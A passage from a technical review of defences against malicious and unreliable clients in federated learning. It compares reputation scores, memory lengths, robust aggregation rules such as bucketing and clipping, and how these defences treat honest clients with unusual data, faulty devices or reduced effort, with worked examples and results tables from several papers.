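MAB-RFL's counts never expire. A client with 20 accepted updates and five rejected ones has B = 21 and M = 6, so its chance of selection is 21/27, or 78%, even if the five rejections are the most recent. After 20 acceptances, it would take 20 rejections to lower the chance to 50%, or about 30 rounds on average. The audit has caught all 20 of these updates, so they do no damage themselves. But each takes a place in the round, and each further update is another that the audit could miss.

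The 2023 paper criticises MAB-RFL for this and adds a window of recent behaviour. The server calculates the share of a client's updates that were accepted, both over the client's whole record and over the last ten times it was selected, again adding one to each count. It bases the chance of selection on the lower share, so a client needs both a good overall record and good recent conduct. The server lets every client take part in the first ten rounds so that it has a full window for each before it starts choosing.

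Gradual forgetting is an alternative to a fixed window. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network without a central server. After each round, participants multiply both counts by 0.95 and then add the new result, so the sum of the two counts can never exceed 20. The table compares the three rules for a client that begins with 20 accepted updates.

| Rejections since then | Whole record (MAB-RFL) | Counts discounted by 0.95 | Lower of whole record and last ten |
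|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 5 | 78% | 68% | 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 49% | 8% |

The window reacts fastest, but an honest client that the audit has misjudged recovers slowly. The window counts selections, not rounds, so a client keeps its bad record while it goes unselected. After ten rejections in a row, the client waits 12 rounds on average for its next selection. Even if the audit accepts all its updates from then on, the client needs about 27 rounds to get back to an even chance of selection.

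The window was designed for clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour, but the 2023 experiments included no such clients, so they don't measure how much it helps against them. Jia and colleagues tested a closer case in a 2026 deployment on 1,000 rented machines. Of the 200 machines available for training, a fifth had a 40% chance of sending an incorrect update. When machines were chosen partly by reputation, 91.9% of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8% when they were chosen at random. A round succeeded if it finished on time and did not reduce the model's accuracy on a public set of test images.

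The scores took about 50 rounds to separate, with honest clients above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. Until then, the method did no better than plain averaging. The lower figure is surprising, because a client that misbehaves 40% of the time should settle near 0.6 by the paper's own formula. A Beta score estimates how often a client misbehaves but doesn't measure how much harm it does each time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a client that builds trust before attacking would delay detection, and leave the analysis of such clients to future work.

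### FLARE's three-part score

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, address changing behaviour more directly. They replace the simple count of acceptances and rejections with a score between 0 and 1 that combines three kinds of evidence:

- *Consistency* is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the running average of its own past updates. The server smooths it over time, giving 70% of the weight to the previous value.
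- *Statistical normality* depends on how far the update lies from the average of the round, after the server has divided each parameter's difference by its usual spread. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then declines exponentially, to 0.37 at a distance of 4.5.
- *Regularity* is 70% participation in recent rounds and 30% steadiness of response times. Younesi and colleagues include it to catch free-riders and clients that are active only now and then.

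Of the three signs of honesty, regularity is the most questionable, because a phone on a poor connection may have erratic response times and a client's participation depends partly on how often the server selects it.

Theweights of the three parts change from round to round. The server gives a part more weight if that part spreads the clients' scores widely and separates clients with bad records from the others. Early in training the server emphasises normality, because honest updates still vary a good deal over time, and later it emphasises consistency. If the pattern of past detections suggests that clients are alternating between good and bad behaviour, the server doubles the importance of regularity before it recalculates the weights.

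The server compares the combined score, R, with a threshold that also moves:

Θ = 0.5 + 0.4 · (convergence) − 0.5 · (share of suspicious clients)

Convergence measures how far the model has stabilised. If it is 0.5 and a fifth of the clients look suspicious, the threshold Θ is 0.6. A client with a score R of 0.6 or more gets full weight. A client that scores between 0.3, half the threshold, and 0.6 gets a weight of R/Θ, so a score of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.75. The server excludes clients that score below 0.3.

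The threshold rises as the model settles but falls when many clients look suspicious. In the example, it would drop to 0.4 if 60% of clients looked suspicious, and the server would exclude only those below 0.2. Younesi and colleagues want to avoid rejecting too many honest clients during an attack, but this makes the defence more lenient as more clients look suspicious.

After each round, a client's reputation rises by 0.05 if its score was above the exclusion line and falls by 0.15 if it was below, so one bad round cancels three good ones. If a client behaves well in 70% of rounds and the server catches every one of its attacks, these steps alone lower its reputation by 0.01 per round on average. If the server catches only half the attacks, they raise it by 0.02 per round.

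### The test with clients that behave well 70% of the time

The 2025 experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in the main comparison. The server chose ten clients per round for 200 rounds. In one test, the malicious clients behaved honestly 70% of the time and attacked the other 30%. A typical client took part in about 20 rounds, so each malicious client attacked in only about six.

| Version of FLARE | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
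|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Without the regularity score | 85.6% | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| Without lasting loss of reputation | 84.7% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| Without reduced weights for doubtful clients | 80.6% | 76.1% | 75.1% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost as high as when the malicious clients sent random noise (88.6%). Both memory and the regularity score appear to have helped, but reducing the weight of doubtful clients helped more than either.

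The size of these differences is hard to trust. FLARE's clients add random noise to their updates for privacy, which normally reduces accuracy somewhat, yet removing the noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.0% to 82.9%. Perhaps the settings suited only the complete version, so removing any part would make the results worse.

The experiments also do not establish how often FLARE misjudges clients. The paper gives F1 scores as a measure of detection, including 0.958 on handwritten digits when there was no attack and therefore no malicious clients to detect. For two of the attacks, the scores are practically the same as the model's accuracy. The F1 scores may measure how well the model classifies images rather than how well the server identifies malicious clients.

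A good reputation is evidence only that a client's updates have passed the audits, and FLARE did much worse against malicious clients that imitated honest ones. Under one such attack, its accuracy fell to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on house numbers, although FLARE was still the best version tested.

Attackers can also regain reputation in other systems by pausing their attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes a test with 20% malicious clients, whose reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30. Some rose again around rounds 40 to 50, when the attackers temporarily sent honest updates. The server uses a moving average with a factor of 0.9 to slow such recoveries. If that means keeping 90% of the old score each round, ten faultless rounds would still raise a score of 0.3 to about 0.76.

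### How much history a server should use

No single length of memory suits every case. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) give theoretical reasons for this in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*. If the same clients are malicious throughout, a method that uses only the current round may never reach a good model, because the noise in a single round can hide a small but persistent bias. Combining several rounds averages out the noise, but if different clients are malicious in every round, no method is certain to succeed. A client's past record can also mislead the server if the client has since changed for innocent reasons, such as a software update that fixed a fault.

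Their own method, DynaBRO, uses a short memory. The clients usually compute gradients on a few examples and occasionally on many more. The server applies a robust aggregation rule separately to each size of batch and combines the results:

g = g₀ + 2^J · (g_J − g_(J−1))

Here g_J is the robust aggregate of gradients computed on 2^J examples, where J is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The rare large batches correct the bias that malicious clients can introduce into the small ones. A check discards the correction if it is implausibly large, as it might be when clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour partway through a batch.

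Over T rounds, DynaBRO uses a history of about log T steps on average, whereas the leading momentum methods use about √T. Ignoring constants, that is about ten steps instead of 100 for a run of 10,000 rounds. Dorfman and colleagues prove that DynaBRO learns almost as fast as the best methods for a fixed set of attackers, if the set of malicious clients changes in no more than about √T rounds. However, the proof assumes that all clients draw from the same data, which is more realistic for volunteers who share a public dataset than for hospitals or phones.

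### Newcomers and clients that return under a new name

A reputation system has to give newcomers a score before they have a record. MAB-RFL, FLARE and OpenCLAW-Nexus start them at 0.5, while Assumpcao and Villas start them at the maximum of 1, which they describe as an optimistic view. A high starting score makes it easier for honest newcomers to take part, but it also makes a bad reputation easier to escape. If clients can freely create new identities, a client gains by registering again whenever its score is below a newcomer's. In MAB-RFL, a client's score falls below that level as soon as it has more rejections than acceptances.

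*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) proposes starting new clients with a score of zero. Clients then can't improve their scores by rejoining under another name, and there is less incentive to create sybils. But an honest newcomer also starts with a score no higher than the worst known offender's.

This drawback is hard to avoid. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a large online community whose members meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Members can see the whole record of an identity, but anybody can take a new one for free. If nobody ever made a mistake, the community could treat newcomers well by threatening to stop all cooperation after a single offence. That threat is useless if a few members are malicious or occasionally make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement then achieves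 much more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a good record.

A server that relies on reputation faces much the same choice, although federated learning is not a game between pairs. Friedman and Resnick discuss two solutions. The community can charge an entry fee, which allows it to trust newcomers but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Alternatively, an outside body can issue each person a single identifier for each community, which would make reputations last without revealing who anyone is.

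OpenCLAW-Nexus bars new identities from coordinating the combining of updates or taking part in the most important votes for their first 100 rounds. In a 2026 test, an attacker added 300 invented identities to 1,000 honest machines. The network's decisions to accept or reject a new model were correct 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when new identities only had to solve a computational puzzle. Jia and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy partly to the newcomers' low reputation, but the waiting period may well matter more. The newcomers' score of 0.5 is not very low. With honest machines above 0.85, the 300 identities would hold up to 15% of all reputation while making up 23% of the network.

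Jia and colleagues also found that reputation should carry only moderate weight in client selection. It made up 30% of each client's selection score, and hardware, current workload and connection speed made up the rest. Higher weights penalised newcomers too much and reduced the number of successful rounds.

FLARE and the defence that Shrestha and Joshi (2026) describe in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* both assume that clients cannot forge identities. The results therefore provide little evidence of how either defence would handle clients that leave and return under a new name.

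### Honest clients with a bad record

Wrongly rejected clients have the opposite problem, because they must take part to improve their records but a bad record keeps them out. In FLARE's experiments, the server chose at random only among clients that met the reputation threshold. Read literally, the published algorithm also updates the reputations of clients that did not take part, so an excluded client loses another 0.15 every round. Younesi and colleagues intend FLARE to let temporarily unreliable clients redeem themselves, but it is not clear how a client could do so once the server stops selecting it.

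MAB-RFL at least leaves every client some chance of selection, although the compounding described above can make that chance small. FedMAST, for example, rejected 69% of the updates from the five honest clients it misjudged most often. If MAB-RFL based its counts on FedMAST's decisions, those clients would end up with a 31% chance of selection and would contribute to fewer than 10% of rounds.

Shrestha and Joshi measured wrongful rejection directly. Their server tests each update on 1,000 images that it holds and compares the change in accuracy with the changes from other clients' updates in the round. It also checks the direction and length of the update. In the 2026 experiments, ten of 50 clients took part in each round, and 20% of all clients trained on handwritten digits with wrong labels.

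| Clients' data | Honest updates wrongly rejected | Malicious updates missed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Very uneven | 23.1% | 11.4% |

With no attackers and moderately uneven data, the server still rejected about 10% of updates. These rejections did not affect later selection, because Shrestha and Joshi chose clients at random to study the audit on its own. Under FLARE's rule, which raises reputation by 0.05 or lowers it by 0.15, an honest client whose score fell below the threshold in 23% of its rounds would barely keep its reputation from falling.

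In their system, trust in a client also falls by about 2% for each round the client is inactive, so it halves after 35 rounds. This prevents a client from relying on an old good record, but if the server selected clients by trust, those it passed over would become even less likely to be chosen.

Recording how close each decision was can soften the effect of wrongful rejections. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) combines the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, so a client just outside the accepted range loses less reputation than one far outside it.

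A server can also reduce the weight of doubtful updates without rejecting any. Shrestha and Joshi tested this with the same trust scores. On very uneven data, the model reached 96.4% accuracy with weighting alone and 95.3% when the server also rejected updates and trimmed extreme values. Weighting alone did better even though it accepted every malicious update. The malicious clients in this test only mislabelled digits, which may not do enough harm to show the benefit of rejecting their updates.

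## Honest clients with unusual data and attackers who imitate them

A better audit would wrongly reject fewer honest clients, but no audit that relies only on updates can avoid such mistakes entirely. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when honest clients' data differ, malicious clients can cause an error that no training method can remove.

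### One set of updates with two explanations

Suppose nine clients send 0 for some parameter and a tenth sends 10. If all ten are honest, the server should use their mean, which is 1. If the tenth client is malicious, the server should use the mean of the other nine, which is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other answer is wrong by more than that in one of the two cases.

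The general result uses the malicious share, δ, and the heterogeneity, ζ², which is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. In the proof, a share δ of the clients send gradients that differ from the rest by ζ/√δ. Including these clients moves the mean by δ · ζ/√δ, or ζ√δ, and in one of the two cases the server must be wrong by at least half of that. The squared error is therefore at least

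δζ²/4

With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 10, the formula gives 0.25, the square of the 0.5 in the example. The error is the squared slope of the honest clients' average loss, as in the analysis by Allouah and colleagues.

Observing more rounds doesn't help, because in each round the tenth client would send the same update whether it was honest or malicious. Its history doesn't help either, because malicious clients can also behave consistently. FLDetector and reputation systems rely on that history, so they have the same limit. Only outside evidence would help, such as clean examples of the same unusual kind of data.

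### How much damage an imitator can do

Attackers are limited for the same reason. If the operator knows that ζ² is at most 10, the tenth client can send at most about 10.5, and so move the mean by about 1.05, before the values become too spread out for all ten clients to be honest. If it sent 1,000, the server could conclude that at least one client was malicious. With one malicious client among 100 and the same limit on ζ², an imitator can move the mean by only about 0.32.

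Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a good aggregation rule can reduce the error to the order of δζ², plus terms that shrink during training, so imitators can do only limited damage to average performance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) has since proved a tight lower bound for training in which clients send momentum vectors. If honest clients do not differ at all, the error floor disappears. According to *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), malicious clients then cannot deviate without standing out, and the server can readily exclude them.

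The floor also disappears if honest clients come to agree as the model improves. Karimireddy and colleagues analyse the case in which the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean is at most B² times the squared length of the mean. The mean is zero at the best possible model, so every honest gradient must be zero there too. This can happen if the model is large enough to fit all the honest clients' data at once. Training can then reach the best model despite malicious clients, provided that

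B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With a malicious share of 10% and c = 1, B must be below about 0.41, so honest gradients may typically differ from their mean by no more than 41% of its length. That is a demanding condition for clients with very different data.

Karimireddy and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that a large model can fit every client's data. This assumption is less realistic when honest clients want different outputs for the same input. For example, if two people finish the same sentence differently, a single keyboard model can't be right for both.

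Such clients may be better off without a fully shared model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) lets each client train its own final layer, while the server combines the rest of the model with a robust rule. Its error bound has no permanent term for heterogeneity. In the example with ten clients, the tenth could keep its 10 and the others their 0. The approach assumes that the clients' tasks have enough in common for the shared layers to help them all.

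### Why rare inputs are less protected

The limit on imitators applies to the average loss, so it offers little protection against a backdoor on rare inputs. If one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the test data, getting them all wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Few honest clients hold such examples, so few honest updates correct the error, as with the 1s in the FoolsGold experiments.

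Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (*Attack of the Tails*, 2020) planted errors on rare inputs with only 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious. They found that attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest users with diverse data. People in small groups can therefore be harmed by both the backdoor and the defence. In 2026, FedMAST blocked backdoors far more reliably, but it also rejected many honest updates.

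### Bucketing and clipping

Robust aggregation can ignore a large part of the federation even without attackers. Suppose six clients send −1 and five send +1. The mean is about −0.09, but the median is −1 and Krum also picks a −1, so both rules ignore almost half the clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing* as a remedy. In each round the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. If the server puts the 11 clients into pairs, with one left over, many pairs contain a −1 and a +1, which cancel. The median of the averages is then 0 in 87% of random pairings.

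Bucketing averages the values from groups of s clients, which reduces the expected squared distance between honest values by a factor of s. But one malicious client spoils its whole group's average, so the share of malicious inputs can rise by up to the same factor. Krum's guarantee requires this higher share to stay below a quarter, and the median's requires it to stay below half. Bucketing also does little for a single unusual client. If nine clients send 0 and one sends 10, pairing them gives four averages of 0 and one of 5, and the median is still 0.

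The experiments, from the early 2020s, used handwritten digits. The test without attackers had 20 clients, and each digit was rarer than the one before. In the other test, five of 25 clients were malicious and imitated honest behaviour. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attackers | With bucketing | Accuracy, imitators | With bucketing |
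|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Without attackers, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common of the ten digits, so the model was useless for the others despite an accuracy of 80% or 90%.

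The imitators did little harm to the plain mean, which was more accurate than any of the robust rules. They did more harm to Krum and the medians, which give too little weight to some honest clients even without an attack. Bucketing helped these rules considerably, though Krum's accuracy remained poor. Five malicious clients can corrupt five of the 13 groups, or 38%, well above the 25% that Krum's guarantee allows.

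*Centred clipping* did nearly as well as the mean without bucketing. The server starts from a guess, v, and limits how far each update can pull the result away from it:

v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is client i's update and τ is the limit. With a guess of 0 and a limit of 5, the server counts the tenth client's 10 as a 5 and arrives at 0.5, the best compromise in the original example. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual clients without excluding any of them, but the right limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which the operator may not know.

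*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later criticised bucketing because its random groups may not reduce the differences between honest updates in some rounds. Allouah and colleagues instead averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, which gave consistently lower error.

### What honest minorities lose

Later research supports the 2019 survey's warning about users with unusual data. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues showed that wrongful exclusion particularly affects minority groups. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) add that defences that often flag honest outliers still let carefully made malicious updates through.

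Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, counted such mistakes on three datasets, each with one malicious client. The minority clients held records of Black people in the income data, South Asian men in the Olympic data, and divorced people in the bank data. One audit flagged updates unusually far from the average. The other grouped clients by declared attributes, such as ethnicity, and looked for outliers within each group. The rates below assume that every client sent one update in each of the 100 rounds.

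| Data | Honest minority clients | Their updates flagged, distance from average | Their updates flagged, comparison within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 19 | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Olympic athletes | 29 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Bank marketing | 19 | 14.3% | 8.3% |

Comparing similar clients reduced these false positives by more than 40%. But the method requires clients to reveal sensitive attributes, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of federated learning, and a malicious client could declare false ones. *FedVal*, by Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, aims for both robustness and fairness between groups without asking clients for extra information.

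In most settings, the distance audit wrongly rejected minority and majority clients at rates less than three percentage points apart. It must therefore have raised many false alarms about honest majority clients too.

Grouping also raised accuracy. On the income data, with two local training steps, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.9% for Black people and from 93.6% to 98.7% for everyone else. The gap between them widened slightly, though it narrowed when clients took five steps. The absolute figures are hard to trust, because a model trained centrally on the same data reached only 87.3% and 90.2%.

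Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, measured how much defences can reduce accuracy for an honest client with unusual data. Six honest clients trained a model to compute the logical function OR, which is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. One client held the only examples of one combination of inputs. Plain averaging produced a model with 100% accuracy. Krum and the trimmed mean treated the unusual client as malicious, and accuracy on its data fell to 50%. Overall accuracy fell only to 92%, because accuracy on the other five clients' data did not change.

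Nobody attacked the model in this test, but both defences were set to discard something in every round. Rance and Svoboda consider this realistic because operators do not know how many attackers to expect. They also found that Krum consistently ranked some clients as less trustworthy than others even when the data were distributed at random.

An audit that looks only for anomalies cannot always tell an honest client with unusual data from an attacker who imitates one. Suppose it learned to accept the unusual client in the OR task. If the operator then changed the task so that this client's examples were wrong, the client could send the same update and the audit would accept it again. Rance and Svoboda conclude that for some datasets an audit must either reject some honest clients or accept some malicious ones. The two-explanations argument therefore applies to detection as well as averaging.

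The harm on real data was smaller in some cases and much larger in others. On census records, the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon data grew by a median of 0.5 percentage points with Krum and 1.9 with the trimmed mean. A defence that adds a little random noise widened the gap by 51.7 points, even though it never rejects a client.

Judging updates by their results can also go wrong. Rance and Svoboda tested an audit that rejects any update that makes the model's accuracy much less even across groups. In a task like the OR example, it rejected the only client with a certain combination of inputs, and accuracy on that client's data fell to 75%. Learning something new can make a model temporarily worse at other things, so an audit that measures effects only one round ahead may reject data that would eventually help everybody.

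### Faulty devices

A client with a broken scanner is honest, but its updates may be as harmful as an attacker's. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, propose a defence that excludes both kinds of client without needing to know how many there are. The server compares the directions of the clients' models and calculates each client's average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from all the others. The inverse of that average is the client's density, rd, which is high if the client has close company. The outlier factor of client p is the average, over all other clients o, of

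rd(o) / rd(p)

Suppose three healthy clients are 0.1 apart and a faulty one is 0.5 from each of them. The healthy clients get a factor of about 0.8 and the faulty one about 2.1. The server sorts the factors, finds the largest gap between neighbouring values and excludes every client above the gap.

In the 2024 experiments, ten clients trained a model to classify images of bowel tissue. Faulty clients had images with defects such as grease spots, and malicious clients sent noisy or reversed updates. In the harder tests, four clients each had a 75% chance of sending a bad update. The table compares ASMR with Multi-Krum set to remove three clients per round.

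| Source of bad updates | Missed by ASMR | Healthy clients flagged by ASMR | Missed by Multi-Krum | Healthy clients flagged by Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defects | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Random noise | 0% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Reversed updates | 0% | 0% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Mixture of all three | 2.0% | 4.0% | 13.2% | 9.5% |

When exactly three clients sent bad updates in every round, Multi-Krum made no mistakes. ASMR's advantage is that it adapts when the number changes.

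The server does not learn whether an excluded client is faulty or malicious. Because clients with faulty devices are honest, ASMR's perfect score on image defects amounts to a false positive rate of about 30%. The distinction between faulty and malicious clients matters because a hospital would want to know that its scanner needs cleaning, and permanent exclusion or a lasting loss of reputation would punish it for an accident.

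The results may not carry over to federations where healthy clients have unusual data or malicious clients cooperate. Every client had a random share of the same images, so no healthy client had unusual data, and Konstantin and colleagues assumed that malicious clients did not cooperate. There is always a largest gap between clients' factors unless the factors are identical, so the published rule otherwise excludes at least one client even when all are healthy. The experiments hardly tested this case, because with four unreliable clients a round has only a 0.4% chance of containing no bad updates.

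### Clients that save effort

Some clients do less work than they promised, though they neither attack the model nor suffer from faults. *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls them "pseudo-honest". In its experiments, some performed only a fifth of their local training and others skipped half the rounds. A third group worked properly for the first 60 of 200 rounds and then did less, and some clients coordinated their reduced effort in small groups.

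The server scores each client after every round. Half of the score depends on how closely the client's update matches the direction of the round's combined update, 30% on its participation in recent rounds, and 20% on how little the length of its updates varies. The server then computes the client's new reputation as 90% of the old reputation plus 10% of the new score. Reputation affects the client's weight in the average, its chance of selection and its reward.

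When 40% of clients saved effort, the model reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 73.8% with FedTrust (an earlier trust-based defence), 70.2% with Krum and 68.4% with plain averaging. Honest clients' reputations stayed above 0.85, while the reputations of clients that always trained too little fell below 0.3 by round 100. A separate check for similar updates detected 85% of the coordinated groups, with a false positive rate below 5%.

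Cai and colleagues report the same 77.1% accuracy when 60% of clients save effort, which suggests an error. The reputations also don't fit the published formulas. The measure of steadiness cannot exceed zero, so even a perfect client could score at most 0.8. With a tenth of the clients selected at random each round, a typical honest client could hardly exceed 0.53.

Cai and colleagues do not report how often the main score penalises honest clients. Like FLARE's score, it could penalise those with poor connections or unusual data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that incentive schemes may punish honest clients who do not conform.

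The incentives themselves are weaker for such clients. The reward is η · r · α, where η sets the general level of payment, r is reputation and α is agreement with the combined update. According to Cai and colleagues, full effort pays if

η > ε / (Δr · α)

where ε is the cost a client saves by doing less and Δr is the reputation it would lose. If ε is 1 and Δr is 0.5, a client with an agreement of 0.8 needs η to be above 2.5. An honest client with unusual data and an agreement of 0.2 needs it to be above 10. At any level in between, the scheme would give the typical client a reason to work properly and the unusual one a reason to slacken.

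Other clients do the training but try to tilt the shared model towards their own data. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls these clients "selfish" and points out that they can make the model worse for everybody else. Every honest client also pulls the model towards its own data, so selfish clients may differ only in degree. Limiting each client's influence, for example by clipping, at least doesn't require the server to judge motives.

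## Reputation tested with real users of a web-page classifier

In most of the experiments so far, researchers simulated the clients by dividing up an existing dataset. Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, also recruited 50 people to label web pages and tested a reputation system on their labels. Real people can honestly disagree about the right label, which is a difficulty that a divided dataset lacks.

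### The task

The classifier is meant to warn people when they open a page on a sensitive subject, where trackers may be recording the visit. It sorts pages into health, politics, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity and a sixth category for everything else. An earlier classifier, trained centrally on pages from before the pandemic, was 88% accurate on health pages but only 53% accurate on pages about COVID-19. It needed new labels, but users would lose privacy by reporting the sensitive pages they had visited.

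In the federated version, a browser extension trains a small neural network on the user's own labels and sends only the update. In a 2022 simulation without attackers, federated averaging was less accurate than central training by a mean of 5.76 percentage points. The gap was smaller for health (85.3% against 88%) and religion (93.7% against 94%).

### How the server judges an update

The server audits one parameter at a time. If the clients' values for it span a range wider than 2, the server first pulls in the highest and lowest until they fit within that range. It then sorts the values and fits a straight line to them by *repeated median regression*. For each value, the server computes the slope to every other value and takes the median. The line's slope is the median of those medians, which a minority of extreme values can hardly change.

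Suppose five clients send 0.11, 0.19, 0.31, 0.40 and 2.00. The line runs close to the first four values and predicts about 0.53 for the fifth, far below 2.00. The server gives each value a confidence score, which is 1 near the line and falls in inverse proportion to the distance further out. If the score is 0.1 or less, the server replaces the value with the median, here 0.31, and records a rejection. It leaves the client's other parameters unchanged.

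Chu and colleagues criticise earlier defences for discarding the updates of whoever first labels a new kind of page. Their own audit also compares each client with the majority, so it has the same problem, though milder because it replaces single values instead of discarding the whole update.

### From rejected values to a trust score

*Subjective logic* describes trust in a client by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. According to *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019), Kang and colleagues had already used it to select clients, and *MURIM* (2025) uses it to set clients' rewards. In the web-page study, P is the number of a client's values that the server accepts in a round and N the number it rejects:

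belief = κP / (κP + ηN + W)

disbelief = ηN / (κP + ηN + W)

uncertainty = W / (κP + ηN + W)

By default κ is 0.3 and η is 0.7, so a rejection counts more than twice as much as an acceptance. W is 2 and represents the doubt before any evidence. The client's score for the round is its belief plus half its uncertainty, so a client the server knows nothing about scores 0.5.

The server then takes a weighted average of the scores from recent rounds, multiplying each score's weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for each round that has passed. It drops scores more than ten rounds old. The table follows a client whose model has 20 parameters, half of which the server rejects in the second round.

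| Round | Accepted | Rejected | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score for the round | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

After round 3, the latest score has a weight of 1, the bad one 0.61 and the first 0.37, which gives 0.71.

Before combining the updates, the server rescales all reputations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If two other clients have reputations of 0.88 and 0.40, theirs become 1 and 0, and our client's becomes 0.65. Our client then supplies 39% of the combined update and the client with 0.88 supplies the other 61%. This step is harsh on honest clients, because even with reputations of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the client with 0.90 would contribute nothing.

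Subjective logic is less useful here than it looks from the formulas. Its advantage over a simple percentage is that it includes a measure of uncertainty, which is high for a new client. But this server counts every parameter as a separate observation, so a client with a million accepted parameters has an uncertainty of 0.0007% after a single round. For models of that size, the score depends almost entirely on the share of rejected parameters, and is about 0.79 if the server rejects 10% of them and 0.5 if it rejects 30%.

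### The convergence theorem

Chu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the model after t rounds and the best model, w*, is at most

(1 − Lr)^t · ‖w(0) − w*‖ + (√N · Δ₁ + Δ₂) / L

Here r is the learning rate, L limits how quickly gradients can change, and N is now the number of parameters in the model. The first term fades as training goes on. If Lr is 0.1, half a percent of the initial distance remains after 50 rounds. The second term is a permanent gap. The malicious share, p, enters through Δ₂, which has the form

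Δ₂ = c₁ + c₂ · (c₃/√(1 − p) + c₄ + p)

The constants depend on the number of clients, the amount of data they hold and how much their gradients vary. Going from 10% to 30% malicious clients triples the last term and raises the c₃ term by 13%. The theorem applies only if the bracketed expression stays below one half, so malicious clients must always be a minority.

It also assumes that every client takes part in every round, that gradients have limited size and variance, and that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction). The loss of a neural network with several layers, like the one in the study, isn't strongly convex. For Δ₂, the proof uses a result on the median by Yin and colleagues, which requires honest clients to draw their data from the same distribution.

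Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. Δ₁ bounds the error that remains after the audit and the reputation weighting. With ten clients and the default settings, the published formula for Δ₁ approaches at least 180 for large models, even though the audit has already limited each parameter's values to a range of 2. The proof also uses L at a step that requires μ, so training may converge more slowly than the theorem states. The proof also omits the rescaling of reputations. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

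### Simulated attackers

The main simulations, from 2022, gave ten clients uneven shares of a collection of 442,190 web pages and ran for 100 rounds. The table shows the results without attackers. The figures for plain averaging come from the paper's first version. Accuracy fluctuated, so a method could reach 82% and then settle lower.

| Method | Rounds to reach 82% accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
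| Reputation | 24 | 82.13% |
| Plain averaging | 65 | 81.70% |
| Trimmed mean | 47 | 80.76% |
| Median | not reached | 79.94% |

Reputation mainly saved time, since the final accuracy was less than half a point above that of plain averaging.

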